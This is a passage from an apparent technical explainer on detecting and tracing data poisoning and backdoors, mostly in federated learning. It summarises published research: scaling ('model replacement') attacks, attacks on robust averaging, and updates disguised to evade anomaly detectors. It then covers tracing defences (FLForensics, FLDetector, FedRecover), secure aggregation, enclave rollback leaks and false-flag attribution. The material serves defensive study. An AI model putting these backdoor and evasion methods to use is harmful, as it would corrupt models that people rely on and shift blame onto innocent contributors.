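innocent ones. The precision is

225 / (225 + 9,998) ≈ 2.2 percent

so about 98 of every 100 flagged conversations are innocent, even though the detector is right about 99 percent of the time. There are simply so many innocent conversations that a small error rate produces more hits than the attack does.

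The precision of the same detector depends heavily on the share of poisoned records, which helps to explain why published results differ so much:

| Poisoned share of the data | Test with this share | Precision with 90% detected and 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Image backdoors traced by Shan and colleagues | 91% |
| 2.5% | Lowest share tested by Thota and Nilizadeh | 70% |
| 0.25% | The 125 images in the tests by Li and colleagues | 18% |
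| 0.025% | The shop's 250 conversations | 2% |

A detector can seem ready for use when tested on data that is 10% poisoned, yet be nearly useless against an attack that poisons a smaller share. In pretraining, the poisoned share can be far smaller still.

An AUC can be misleading for the same reason. If the scores of poisoned and innocent records follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.865 that wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent records would find about 22 percent of the poisoned ones. With an AUC of 0.604, it would find 2.5 percent, only slightly more than the 1 percent expected by chance. For the shop, even the better detector would flag 55 poisoned conversations along with about 10,000 innocent ones.

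### Narrowing the list with intake records

Reading 10,000 conversations is possible but slow. The shop can shorten the list using the fields it recorded at intake, without further analysis of the text.

Arrival time is often the easiest field to use. The shop can ask older versions of its chatbot the same question. If version 3.2 recommends the fraudulent seller and version 3.1 doesn't, the cause is probably among the conversations that arrived between the two training runs, which might be a tenth of the data. The route may narrow the search further. If the first few confirmed cases all came through the shop's phone app, and the app supplied a fifth of that period's conversations, the investigator can start with those, which are 2% of the data. The contributor identifier shows which accounts have several flagged conversations.

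In this table, all the poisoned conversations came through the app in that period, from 25 accounts with ten conversations each. Honest users of the app also have ten conversations each, and the detector's errors are independent.

| Flagged records that the investigator keeps | Poisoned | Innocent | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 225 | 9,998 | 2% |
| Those from the suspicious period | 225 | 998 | 18% |
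| Those that also came through the app | 225 | 198 | 53% |
| Those that are also from an account with at least three flagged records | 225 | Fewer than 1 | Over 99% |

Once the shop has identified the accounts, it can expand from the flagged records to everything those accounts contributed, as described earlier, and also recover the 25 poisoned conversations that the detector missed.

The contributor field can also improve the scores themselves. Influence estimates for single records are noisy, but averaging partly cancels the errors. Under the same bell-curve assumption, averaging the scores of ten records from each account would raise an AUC of 0.604 to about 0.80, and one of 0.865 to more than 0.99. Averaging also suits the way poison works because it measures the combined effect of an account's records.

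Real investigations will be less clear-cut than the one in the table. If the attacker used 250 accounts with one conversation each, the last step would discard every poisoned record. Time and route would still help, and accounts that all became active in the same week might stand out. If the detector tends to misjudge a certain style of writing, its false alarms will also fall mostly on people who write that way.

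The time filter can miss older poison, which may build up unnoticed until there is enough of it to change the model. If 80 poisoned conversations were already in the data for version 3.1 and another 170 arrived before version 3.2, the behavior would seem to come entirely from the second batch. An investigator who looked only at data added between the two versions would leave the first 80 in place, and the attacker would need to add fewer the next time. It is therefore safer to use these filters to decide what to read first, then search the older data for anything connected to the accounts and texts that turn up.

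### How an attacker could frame an innocent contributor

When an investigation can identify a contributor, people have a reason to manipulate it. Influence scores depend on the output the investigator starts from, and an outsider may have supplied that output. Shan and colleagues describe a "false flag" attack, in which someone crafts an input so that the trace leads to an innocent data provider. They expect this to be harder than an ordinary attack because the attacker needs access to the training data, but anyone can get much of that data if the model was trained on public datasets.

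Simpler ways to misdirect blame, such as posting from a stolen account or planting text for honest users to copy, need no knowledge of the model. If the provenance system lists every past editor of a wiki page as an author, poisoned text on that page would implicate all of them. In each case, attribution could identify the right training record and still lead to the wrong person.

People inside an investigation can also distort it. Different attribution methods often rank records differently, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim and ignore negative results from the others. A developer could do this to blame a labeling company for the developer's own mistake. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that "unwarranted blame" can occur even when everyone is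 honest, and that some removal requests may be meant to do harm. For example, a company might use influence scores to argue for removing a competitor's material from a model.

As a precaution, the investigator can choose the attribution methods and thresholds before seeing any contributor identifiers, and can also trace bad outputs that the developer's own testers found. The strongest check is to retrain the model, or a smaller version of it, once without the suspected records and once without an equal number of other records from the same period. If the behavior disappears only when the suspected records are left out, they probably caused it.

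Retraining can't show who wrote the records or whether that person meant any harm. Shan and colleagues say that a developer can assign blame only with effective provenance data, and that a person should confirm the result before any lasting decision. The log must also be safe from alteration by either the attacker or the accuser. If a hundred accounts posted the same poisoned text, reliable arrival times would show which posted it first. It is best to question that account's owner first, although the owner may also have copied the text from elsewhere.

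## Finding malicious clients in federated learning

In federated learning, the server doesn't have access to the training records, so it can't trace a bad output to them. It can still look for the clients whose updates caused the bad output if it has kept each update and a record of which client sent it.

### How one update can dominate an average

In each training round, the clients that the server has picked train the current model on their own data and send back the difference between their version and the one they received. The server combines these differences and adds the result to the model. In federated averaging, the standard method, the rule is

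wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η · Σᵢ (nᵢ/n) · gᵢ

where wₜ stands for the weights in round t, gᵢ for the update from client i, nᵢ for the number of training examples on that client, n for the total across the picked clients, and η for the step size. A client with twice as much data counts twice as much. If the server doesn't check the numbers, a client can gain influence by overstating how much data it has.

Suppose ten clients have equal amounts of data, η is 1, and one of the model's weights stands at 1. Nine honest clients each send an update of +0.1 for this weight. The tenth is malicious and wants the weight to become 5, a change of +4. If it sends +4, the average is

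(9 × 0.1 + 4) / 10 = 0.49

and the weight only rises to 1.49. If it multiplies its update by ten and sends +40, the average is

(9 × 0.1 + 40) / 10 = 4.09

and the weight becomes 5.09. One client has overruled the other nine.

A server could prevent this by taking the median of the ten updates, which is 0.1, or by capping each update at 0.2, which gives an average of 0.11. These defenses become less reliable when many malicious clients work together, or when honest clients' data differ so much that their updates also vary widely.

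### Backdoors from a few clients

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, called the scaling attack "model replacement" and tested it in two simulations. One trained an image classifier with 100 clients, ten of them in each round. The other trained a word predictor on the posts of about 83,000 Reddit users, 100 of them in each round.

In a single round, one malicious client planted a backdoor that worked almost 100 percent of the time without reducing the model's accuracy on its ordinary task. One round was not enough if the client poisoned its training data but did not scale its update. The backdoor faded as honest clients kept training the model, but even a weak one in the word predictor remained effective for more than 20 rounds.

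An attacker who controls several clients gets more chances to take part in training. In the word predictor, 8 malicious clients out of 80,000 kept the backdoor's average success rate at 50 percent. Attackers who only poisoned their training data needed 400 clients for a similar effect according to the paper's introduction, or 2.5 percent of clients (about 2,000) according to its results section.

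Bagdasaryan and colleagues also trained malicious updates to resemble honest ones, which got them past several anomaly detectors. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), researchers later designed attacks that limited the size of the updates for the same reason, or divided a backdoor among several clients. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) says that model replacement can be highly effective but is less realistic in practical systems than an attack in which several clients send poisoned updates over many rounds.

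### Attacks on robust averaging

Researchers had already proposed replacements for the plain average. The trimmed mean sorts the clients' values for each weight and discards the highest and lowest before averaging. The median keeps only the middle value. Krum chooses one client's whole update, the one most similar to its nearest neighbors.

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, attacked all three. They controlled 20 of 100 clients and tried to make the model less accurate in general, without a backdoor. In each round, they estimated which way the honest updates would move the model and designed their own to push it the other way. These are the error rates for a classifier of handwritten digits:

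| Averaging rule | No attack | Attacker sees only its own clients | Attacker sees all clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 28% | 32% |

Random noise from the same 20 clients had almost no effect, so the harm came from the design of the updates. Krum did worst, perhaps because it relies on a single client's update in each round. Fang and colleagues also tried rejecting updates that made the model worse on a set of trusted examples. This worked against the attack on the trimmed mean but not against the one on Krum.

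The attacks began to work when the attacker controlled about 10 to 15 percent of the clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed far fewer against a plain average, so robust rules make an attack harder.

### How realistic are the attacks?

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that research on attacks that reduce a model's overall accuracy had assumed unrealistically powerful attackers. Two of the four authors worked at Google, whose Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations. An attacker with 25 percent of those clients would control 250 million phones.

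They considered it realistic for an attacker to poison the data on up to 0.1 percent of the clients, or to take full control of up to 0.01 percent. For Gboard, 0.01 percent would be 100,000 phones. At the paper's estimate of $25 per phone, buying them would cost $2.5 million, and the attacker would still have to break into their software and keep it working with each new version of the app.

At these levels, a plain average still worked fairly well. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, data poisoning lowered accuracy from 86.6 to 85.1 percent, and full control of the malicious clients lowered it to 82.9 percent. On a dataset of handwritten characters, the effect of full control is unclear because the paper's introduction reports a drop of 10 percentage points, while its results section reports about 2. Capping the size of updates kept the loss below 1 point in most tests, even with 1 percent of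 clients under attack.

Attacks are less effective in large systems because the server picks few clients at a time. If 0.01 percent of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 per round, the chance that it picks at least one of them is

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5 percent

or about one round in 200.

Shejwalkar and colleagues scored each attack by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so an attack that ruined the model late in training would hardly change the score. This scoring is fair if the server tests the model after every round and keeps the best version, but not if it releases the last one. They also assumed that the operator keeps out Sybil accounts.

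Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test backdoors, so their results do not settle the dispute over them. The word-prediction backdoor experiment used 8 malicious clients out of 80,000, or 0.01 percent, which is the share they call realistic for an attacker with full control. Testing the model's accuracy after each round would not reveal a backdoor. However, the experiment did not cap the size of updates, and a cap would have made the attack harder.

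All of these attacks took place in simulations rather than on deployed systems. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that the real impact on such systems "is not fully understood". A lack of reported incidents would be weak evidence of safety, since an operator that can't see individual updates may never notice a backdoor.

### How FLForensics scores each client

When an attack succeeds, the operator needs to find the clients responsible. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) describe FLForensics in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, and call it the first method for tracing these clients after a poisoned model is already in use. They presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

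During training, the server saves the current model and every client's update in some of the rounds, by default every tenth. The investigation begins when someone finds an input x that the finished model wrongly assigns to a class y. For each client i, the software computes

sᵢ = −Σₜ ηₜ · ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · gᵢ,ₜ

summed over the saved rounds in which the client took part. Here ℓ is the model's error on x if y were the right answer. A positive score means that the client's updates moved the model toward the wrong answer. If the gradient ∇ℓ in one round is (2, −1), the client's update is (−0.5, 0.5) and the step size is 1, that round adds

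−(2 × (−0.5) + (−1) × 0.5) = 1.5

to the score. TracIn scores training records in nearly the same way, but FLForensics uses a client's whole update in place of one record's gradient.

This score alone can make honest clients look malicious. Suppose a backdoor makes an image classifier label any photograph with a certain mark as a truck. A client whose owner mostly photographs trucks also pushes the model toward answering "truck" for every kind of image. The software therefore computes a second score, s′, using a random image with the label "truck". The truck photographer should score high on both images, while an attacker should score high only on the one with the mark.

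This table shows invented scores for 100 clients:

| Clients | s | s′ | s′/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 attackers | 6 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 10 honest clients with many truck photographs | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 70 other honest clients | −1 | −2 | Not needed |

The software then separates the clients in four steps:

1. A clustering algorithm groups clients with similar pairs of scores. It doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance.
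2. The software keeps only the groups with a positive average s, which clears the 70 other honest clients.
3. It computes the ratio of s′ to s for all the remaining clients together. In the example, this is (20 × 1 + 10 × 8) / (20 × 6 + 10 × 4), or about 0.63.
4. It flags every group whose own ratio is no higher than that. The attackers' ratio is 0.17, so it flags them and clears the truck photographers. It judges clients that fit into no group individually, by the same limit.

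The limit in step 3 is a weighted average of the groups' own ratios, so at least one group always falls at or below it. If any group has a positive score, the software will therefore flag some clients as malicious, even when the wrong answer was an ordinary mistake. Jia and colleagues suggest treating the error as ordinary if s and s′ are similar in every suspicious group. In a test with 50 errors of each kind, this check correctly classified 48 of those caused by an attack and 49 of the ordinary ones. An operator should run it before naming any clients.

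### What the guarantee covers

Jia and colleagues also prove that the scores put clients in the right order under certain conditions. They define an attack by two inequalities, which must hold in every saved round for every malicious client i and honest client j:

ℓ(x, y; wₜ + gᵢ) ≤ ℓ(x, y; wₜ + gⱼ)

ℓ(x′, y; wₜ + gᵢ) ≥ ℓ(x′, y; wₜ + gⱼ)

The first inequality means that the malicious update would bring the model at least as close to the attacker's answer on x as the honest one. The second means that it would help no more than the honest one on x′, a genuine example of class y. The proof also assumes that all clients take part in every saved round and that, near the current weights, the error changes along a straight line:

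ℓ(wₜ + g) = ℓ(wₜ) + ∇ℓ(wₜ) · g

Putting this into the first inequality shows that each saved round adds at least as much to the malicious client's score as to the honest one's. The second inequality gives the opposite result for s′. Adding up the rounds gives

sᵢ ≥ sⱼ and s′ᵢ − sᵢ ≤ s′ⱼ − sⱼ

The guarantee covers only the order of the scores, so the gap between attackers and honest clients could still be too small for the clustering algorithm to separate them. The definition also assumes that malicious clients attack in every saved round, but a careful attacker might skip some. The experiments used a random x′ instead of a genuine example and rescaled all updates to the same length, and the proof covers neither change. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold in practice, so the experiments matter more than the theorem.

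### Results against known and adapted attacks

The experiments covered three attacks on each of five datasets, four with images and one with tweets. Most had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. FLForensics classified every client correctly in 11 of the 15 cases, and 95 to 98 percent of them correctly in the other four. It never wrongly flagged more than 3 of 80 honest clients.

Without the second score, the method wrongly flagged between 10 and 16 percent of the honest clients in 13 of the 15 cases. Shan and colleagues' clustering method, developed for centralized data, did worse on CIFAR-10, wrongly flagging 12.5 to 22.5 percent of honest clients, even though Jia and colleagues gave it access to the clients' training data.

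FLForensics also worked when malicious clients attacked less often, as long as the backdoor still worked. When each malicious client had a 20 percent chance of attacking in any round, the method missed 35 percent of them, but the backdoor's success rate fell from 68 to 20 percent. A server should still choose at random which rounds to save and keep the choice secret, because it can't examine updates from an attack in a round it didn't save.

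The method needs a specific wrong answer that the attacker intended. It doesn't work on attacks that lower accuracy in general, like those of Fang and colleagues, because no particular input separates attackers from honest clients.

Phones pose another problem. In most of the experiments, every client took part in every round, as a group of hospitals might. Jia and colleagues also tried picking only 10 percent of the clients per round, and the method still made no mistakes, but in that test the server saved every round. If it saves a random tenth of the rounds, a client that takes part in k rounds is missing from all the saved ones with a probability of

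0.9ᵏ

If the server saves one round in ten, chosen at random, the chance that it saves none of the rounds a client took part in is 35 percent for a client that takes part ten times. For a phone that takes part once, the chance is 90 percent, so the server would usually have nothing from that phone to score. Saving fewer rounds is therefore reasonable with a hundred institutions but a poor choice with millions of phones.

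### Catching malicious clients during training

FLDetector looks for malicious clients before the model is finished. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, start from the idea that an honest client's updates change predictably from round to round, because the client always runs the same training software on its own data. An attacker who designs each update separately breaks this pattern. The server predicts each client's next update as

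ĝᵢ,ₜ = gᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + Hₜ · (wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

where Hₜ is an estimate, shared by all clients, of how quickly updates change as the weights change. It measures the distance between the prediction and the update that actually arrives, and averages this distance over several rounds to get a suspicion score. If the scores fall into separate groups, the server removes the clients in the group with the higher scores and starts training again without them.

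This approach doesn't need a wrong answer to start from, so it can also catch attacks on general accuracy. Zhang and colleagues reported accurate detection of several attacks, including some designed to evade FLDetector. FLDetector did much worse in later tests by Jia and colleagues. Neil Gong was on both teams, so rivalry alone doesn't explain the different results.

| Attack and dataset | Honest clients wrongly flagged by FLDetector | Malicious clients it missed | FLForensics on the same test |
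|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling, handwritten digits | 4% | 5% | No errors |
| Scaling, CIFAR-10 | 54% | 85% | No errors |
| "A little is enough", CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | No errors |

In the last row, FLDetector separated the two groups of clients perfectly but labeled the honest ones as malicious. The attack computes its updates to stay within the normal range, which perhaps made them more predictable than the honest updates. The scaling attack in these tests also used a factor of 1, which doesn't enlarge the updates, because Jia and colleagues wanted malicious clients that were hard to detect during training. A malicious client that only poisons its data and then trains normally produces no irregularity for FLDetector to detect.

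*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detection methods often wrongly remove honest clients, especially when backdoors and attacks on general accuracy occur together. FLDetector also relies on each client's recent updates, which the server won't have for a phone that takes part only occasionally.

A server could use FLDetector to stop crude attacks early and also keep enough updates to run FLForensics if a backdoor appears after release.

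### What it costs to store the updates

An update has as many numbers as the model has parameters. With 100 clients per round, 1,000 rounds, and 10 million parameters at 4 bytes each, keeping everything takes

100 × 1,000 × 10,000,000 × 4 bytes = 4 terabytes

| Parameters | Updates from one round | All 1,000 rounds | Every tenth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4 gigabytes | 4 terabytes | 0.4 terabytes |
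| 1 billion | 400 gigabytes | 400 terabytes | 40 terabytes |

Saving the models adds only 1 percent, because the server saves one model per round alongside 100 updates. Storing 4 terabytes for a phone keyboard costs very little. For a model with a billion parameters, the full history would fill about twenty 20-terabyte hard drives, which a large company can afford but a group of hospitals might not want to buy. If the clients train only a small add-on to a large model, as developers often do in fine-tuning, the server needs to store only the updates to the add-on.

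The models in the FLForensics experiments were much smaller. For CIFAR-10, saving 150 rounds with 100 clients took 15.22 gigabytes. When Jia and colleagues saved only 10 rounds, the method still found every malicious client but wrongly flagged 3 of the 80 honest ones. When they saved 50, it classified every client correctly.

Privacy may be a greater obstacle than storage, since updates can reveal information about the data used to compute them. For this reason, Google's original design for phones kept no individual updates. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that stored updates could expose clients if someone breaks into the server after training.

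### Rebuilding the model without the malicious clients

Once the server has identified the malicious clients, it can retrain the model from scratch with the others. In one FLForensics experiment, the software identified 18 of 20 malicious clients, and retraining without those 18 cut the attack's success rate from 17.4 to 5.6 percent and raised accuracy from 81.9 to 82.8 percent. But retraining requires all the remaining clients to repeat their work. Returning to an earlier version of the model takes less work, but the server often doesn't know when the attack began.

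FedRecover uses the stored history to spare the clients most of this work. It would be simplest to start again and add up the honest clients' old updates, but Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, found that this gave models hardly better than guessing. The clients had computed those updates for the poisoned model, and they no longer fit once the new model develops differently. FedRecover corrects each one:

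ĝᵢ,ₜ = gᵢ,ₜ + Hᵢ,ₜ · (ŵₜ − wₜ)

Here gᵢ,ₜ is the stored update, wₜ is the old model, ŵₜ is the new one, and Hᵢ,ₜ estimates how quickly this client's update changes with the weights. FLDetector makes a similar prediction but uses the same H for all clients, which Cao and colleagues found too inaccurate for recovery.

Errors in the estimates build up, so the server regularly asks the clients for real updates. By default, it does this in the first 20 rounds, the last 5, and every tenth round in between, as well as whenever an estimate looks abnormally large. In a run of 2,000 rounds, the scheduled requests come to

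20 + 5 + 197 = 222 rounds

or 11 percent of the work of full retraining. This fits the average saving of 88 percent that Cao and colleagues measured. In that test, 40 of 100 clients had planted a backdoor that worked every time. After recovery, it worked 1 percent of the time and the model's error rate was 7 percent, the same as after full retraining.

FedRecover usually matched full retraining even when the list of malicious clients was incomplete, but not when the server simply averaged client updates and the detector had missed 40 percent or more of the attackers. In those cases, the missed clients could continue their attack whenever the server requested real updates.

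FedEraser, from *Federated Unlearning* (2020), also uses extra storage to save time, rebuilding the model from stored updates about four times as fast as retraining. A later paper with the same main title, *Federated Unlearning* (2022), describes a method that needs no stored updates. The departing client reverses its own training, and the other clients then train for a few more rounds. This could suit a hospital that wants to withdraw, but it relies on the client's cooperation, which an attacker has no reason to give.

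| Method | What the server needs | Cost compared with retraining | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | A list of clients to exclude | The full cost | All remaining clients repeat their work |
| FedRecover | The list, with all models and updates | About 12% of the clients' work | Large storage, and extra computing for the server |
| FedEraser | The list and stored updates | About a quarter of the time | Large storage |
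| Reversal by the client | The client's cooperation | A few rounds | Unsuitable for attackers |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | About 1,000 clean examples in one test | No work for the clients | Much less accurate if the examples are unrepresentative |

The last method, which Cao and colleagues tested for comparison, doesn't require the server to identify malicious clients. It could be the only option for an operator that kept no updates and can't ask its clients to restart training. But a server without access to the clients' data may struggle to collect a representative set of examples.

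Jia and colleagues suggest using FedRecover after FLForensics. The server would then have to store more data than FLForensics needs, because FedRecover, as tested, starts from the stored updates of every round. For the model with 10 million parameters, the server would need the full 4 terabytes. If it stored only 0.4 terabytes, it could find the attackers but would have to retrain the model in the ordinary way.

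### From a client to a record

A client identifier shows which device or institution sent an update, but not which of its records were bad. Suppose a hospital trains on 10,000 patient records, 50 of them poisoned, and sends the server one update. The update combines the effects of all 10,000 records, and the server can't separate them. FLForensics could identify the hospital, but removing the hospital's contribution would also discard the 9,950 good records.

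Poisoned data from a client such as a bank or hospital may come from its users rather than its staff. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that these institutions collect data from many people, any of whom could submit false information. They consider this a more realistic threat than an attacker taking over the institution's computers, though such data poisoning had no effect in their tests.

The hospital would have to trace the 50 records itself. The server could send it the misclassified input and the saved models, and the hospital could score its own records and look up who supplied them. It can do this only if it recorded each record's provenance at intake. The operator would also have to trust the result, since a dishonest hospital could blame a patient or delete the evidence.

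A phone presents a similar difficulty, because malicious software could have sent the update without the owner's knowledge.

If the hospital deletes the 50 records and stays in the project, the server can't reuse the hospital's old updates, because the poisoned records may have influenced all of them. The hospital would have to compute new updates for every round it took part in. With FedRecover, the other clients could still avoid most of the recomputation.

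## Accountability when client updates are hidden

FLForensics and FedRecover both need a stored copy of each client's update. Many federated systems hide individual updates from the server because an update can reveal what is on a person's phone. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov et al., 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model with at least one weight for every word. Training changes such a weight only if the user has typed the word, so the nonzero entries in the update show which words the user has typed. Secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of all the updates, which is all it needs to train the model.

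### Masks that cancel in the sum

Suppose phones A, B and C have single-number updates of 3, 4 and 40. C is malicious and has multiplied its update by ten to get 40. The phones and the server do all arithmetic modulo 100, so 247 becomes 47 and −8 becomes 92.

Each pair of phones agrees on a random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. A and B choose 27, A and C choose 61, and B and C choose 15.

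| Phone | Update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +27 + 61 | 91 |
| B | 4 | −27 + 15 | 92 |
| C | 40 | −61 − 15 | 64 |
| Sum | 47 | 0 | 247, which counts as 47 |

The server gets the correct sum, but it can't tell from the three messages which phone's update was 40. The malicious phone's message happens to be the smallest. Any other three updates that add up to 47 could have produced the same messages with different masks.

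If a phone loses its connection, the masks it shares with other phones no longer cancel. Each phone therefore gives the others encrypted pieces of its secrets, so the server can rebuild a missing phone's masks if enough of the others respond. A dishonest server could falsely report a phone as missing to unmask its update, so each phone also adds a second, private mask. The other phones help remove either a phone's shared masks or its private mask, but not both. With 1,024 phones and about a million numbers per update, each phone sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masking.

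### Nothing to inspect or subtract

The server can't take a median or cap individual updates because it can't see them. If a backdoor appears after release, FLForensics has no individual updates to score. Even if someone proves that phone C was hostile, the server can't undo its contribution. It would have to subtract C's 40 from the total of 47, but for C it has only 64, which is meaningless without the masks.

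A server that logs who takes part in each round still has some evidence of who sent a harmful update. If 100 of 10,000 clients take part in each round and the model suddenly gets worse in two rounds, only about one honest client will have been in both by chance. But comparing the logs this way works only when the damage is visible, and a backdoor built up from small updates may not cause any visible damage.

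A client's contribution can be removed later if the system stores past updates, even in a form that no single server can read. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Unlearning with Certified Client Removal* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) splits each client's past updates between two servers. Neither server can read the updates alone, but together they can compute a model without a given client's contribution. The paper proves a limit on how far this model can differ from one retrained without that client. The method requires that the servers don't collude, and someone still has to determine which client to remove.

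The 2024 survey *Federated Unlearning* warns that if the server instead lets clients reverse their own training, a malicious client could use the removal to plant a backdoor.

### Testing overlapping groups

Laboratories sometimes pool samples from several people and test individuals only if the pool is positive. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to clients. The server receives a secure sum for each of several overlapping groups, tests each sum for signs of poisoning, and works out which clients could have caused the results.

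Here six clients form four groups, and each client belongs to two of them:

| Group | Members | Result if only A is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | Positive |
| 2 | A, D, E | Positive |
| 3 | B, D, F | Negative |
| 4 | C, E, F | Negative |

The negative results clear B, C, D, E and F, which leaves A. If A and F are both malicious, all four groups test positive and the server can't clear anyone.

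The overlap costs more privacy than the group size suggests. The server can add and subtract the group sums:

(A + B + C) + (A + D + E) − (B + D + F) − (C + E + F) = 2A − 2F

The server now has the exact difference between two clients' updates. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that the method gives the same privacy as secure aggregation among r clients, where r is the smallest number of clients left in any such combination. Here r is 2, whereas ordinary secure aggregation would hide each client's update among all six.

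The experiments used 15 clients in eight overlapping groups of four, arranged so that r was also 4. The server ran the group test once, early in training, by testing each group's model on 100 trusted images. It treated the best-performing cluster of groups as clean. Because such tests can be wrong, the software estimated how likely each client was to be malicious instead of relying on strict elimination.

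When five malicious clients labeled horses as deer in CIFAR-10, the undefended model mistook 38.4 percent of horses for deer. One version of FedGT reduced this to 5.3 percent, but overall accuracy fell from 78.1 to 76.5 percent. Removing only the five malicious clients would have raised overall accuracy to 80.5 percent, so FedGT probably excluded honest clients as well.

Wrongful exclusions matter more when clients have different kinds of data. In a test with skin images, the same version cut the share of melanomas misclassified as moles from 38.7 to 17.7 percent, but overall accuracy fell from 60.3 to 54.9 percent. Xhemrishi and colleagues explain that the method can flag honest clients with unusual data. It could therefore flag a hospital that treats rare cases as an attacker.

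The tests also depended on trusted images that showed the damage. A backdoor with an unknown trigger would probably pass them, because the group's model would still do well on ordinary images. The method is meant for up to about 50 institutions, not millions of phones.

### Limiting the size of a hidden update

A server can also enforce a size limit without seeing the update. Rothblum, Omri and colleagues (2023), in *PINE*, describe a method that uses two servers. The client splits each number in its update into two random-looking parts and sends one to each server. Each server adds up the parts it receives from all clients, and the two totals together give the sum of the updates. The servers also check that each client's update x satisfies

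x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d² ≤ B

where d is the number of entries and B is the limit. Apart from the final sum, they learn only whether the update passed.

This kind of arithmetic starts again from zero after a certain number, as in the example with two digits, so an oversized update can seem small. If it starts again at 101, the update (10, 1) seems to have size zero, because 10² + 1² = 101. Earlier methods prevented this by having clients send every number bit by bit, which increased the data sent by more than 1,500 percent. PINE instead multiplies the entries by random choices of −1, 0 and 1 and adds them up. The result is likely to be large for an oversized update that has wrapped around, but very unlikely to be large for an update within the limit. The check adds 0.49 percent to the data a client sends for an update with a million entries, and 0.13 percent for one with 10 million.

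A limit on update size would stop a client that multiplies its update by ten to outweigh nine others, but not one that trains on poisoned data and stays within the limit. Rothblum and colleagues acknowledge that no method can fully prevent poisoning and that a size limit only reduces the effect of each malicious client. PINE also keeps no history of failures across rounds, so it can reject the same client a hundred times without anyone noticing the repetition.

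### Moving the inspection into protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area that even the computer's operator can't read. Clients can check which program is running before they send it anything. The program can then decrypt individual updates, compare them, discard suspicious ones, and release only the result.

However, an operator who can't look inside an enclave can still control what goes in and restart it from an earlier state. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DIST-FL*, show how this can expose an update. The operator computes the average G₁ of all k updates, then restarts the enclave, withholds one client's update and computes the new average G₂. The missing update is

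k · G₁ − (k − 1) · G₂

In the earlier example with ten clients, the average was 4.09 with the malicious client and would have been 0.1 without it. From these two averages, the operator can calculate 10 × 4.09 − 9 × 0.1 = 40, which is the update that client sent. The operator could recover an honest client's update just as easily.

DIST-FL spreads the work over several servers with enclaves. The leading server can't combine the updates until a majority of the servers have confirmed which updates arrived. It then commits the result to a shared record that nobody can roll back. Wu and colleagues tested what happens when an operator excludes every client with pictures of trucks. Accuracy on trucks was 12.5 percent with a single enclave and 84 percent with DIST-FL. Training took about twice as long with DIST-FL.

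DIST-FL mainly protects clients from dishonest servers. It relies on robust averaging inside the enclave to handle malicious clients, and assumes that nobody can register Sybil accounts or extract secrets through side channels such as computation timing. The shared record contains only the combined result, so an investigator can't retrieve an individual client's update from it. In tests of an alternative design that recorded every update, a round took up to 14 times as long as with a single enclave. A faster option might be to store the encrypted updates elsewhere and let only an approved tracing program decrypt them inside an enclave.

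### How VeilFL identifies repeat offenders

If clients take part anonymously, a server that rejects ten oversized updates can't tell whether ten clients each made a mistake or one client tried ten times. Mishra, Abidin and Preneel (2026), in *VeilFL*, add a fault history to PINE that doesn't name a client after its first fault. The system works in six steps:

1. **Enrollment.** A client proves its identity to an issuer and receives an anonymous credential tied to a secret number u, which the issuer never learns. The issuer stores the client's name next to a code derived from u.
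2. **Submission.** In each round, the client sends its split update to the two servers with a pseudonym computed from u and the round. The pseudonym is always the same within a round but different in the next. The client also attaches an encrypted tracing code and proves that everything comes from one valid credential.
3. **Checking.** The servers exclude clients that submit two different updates under one pseudonym and run the PINE check on the others. Nobody ever decrypts the tracing code of an accepted update.
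4. **Confirming a fault.** If PINE rejects an update or a client has submitted twice, both servers sign a record of the fault and enter it in a public log.
5. **Linking faults.** A tracing committee decrypts the code attached to the faulty submission. The same client always has the same code, so the log can count its faults without knowing its name.
6. **Identification.** After a set number of linked faults, a second committee with different members can convert the tracing code into the one in the issuer's directory. The issuer then looks up the name.

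The last two steps use different keys. The tracing code is U = gᵘ, where g is a public value, and the directory code is J = Kᵘ, where K = g^κ and κ is the second committee's secret. Since

U^κ = g^(u·κ) = Kᵘ = J

the second committee can get from one code to the other, but the first can't. Each committee splits its key among its members, so a minimum number of them must cooperate.

If the threshold is three and PINE rejects a client's updates in rounds 12, 19 and 40, the log lists three seemingly unrelated pseudonyms. The tracing committee finds that they belong to the same client, but the second committee may help identify the client only after the third fault. A single innocent software error would not expose the client's name.

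On a laptop processor, creating a submission took a median of 2.11 milliseconds and checking one took 3.01, or 1.86 each when the software checked them in batches of 1,000. At that rate, checking submissions from 6,500 phones would take about 12 seconds. The system adds 1,248 bytes to each client's messages, and neither committee needed more than 4.3 milliseconds for its calculation. These times don't include PINE, the network or training.

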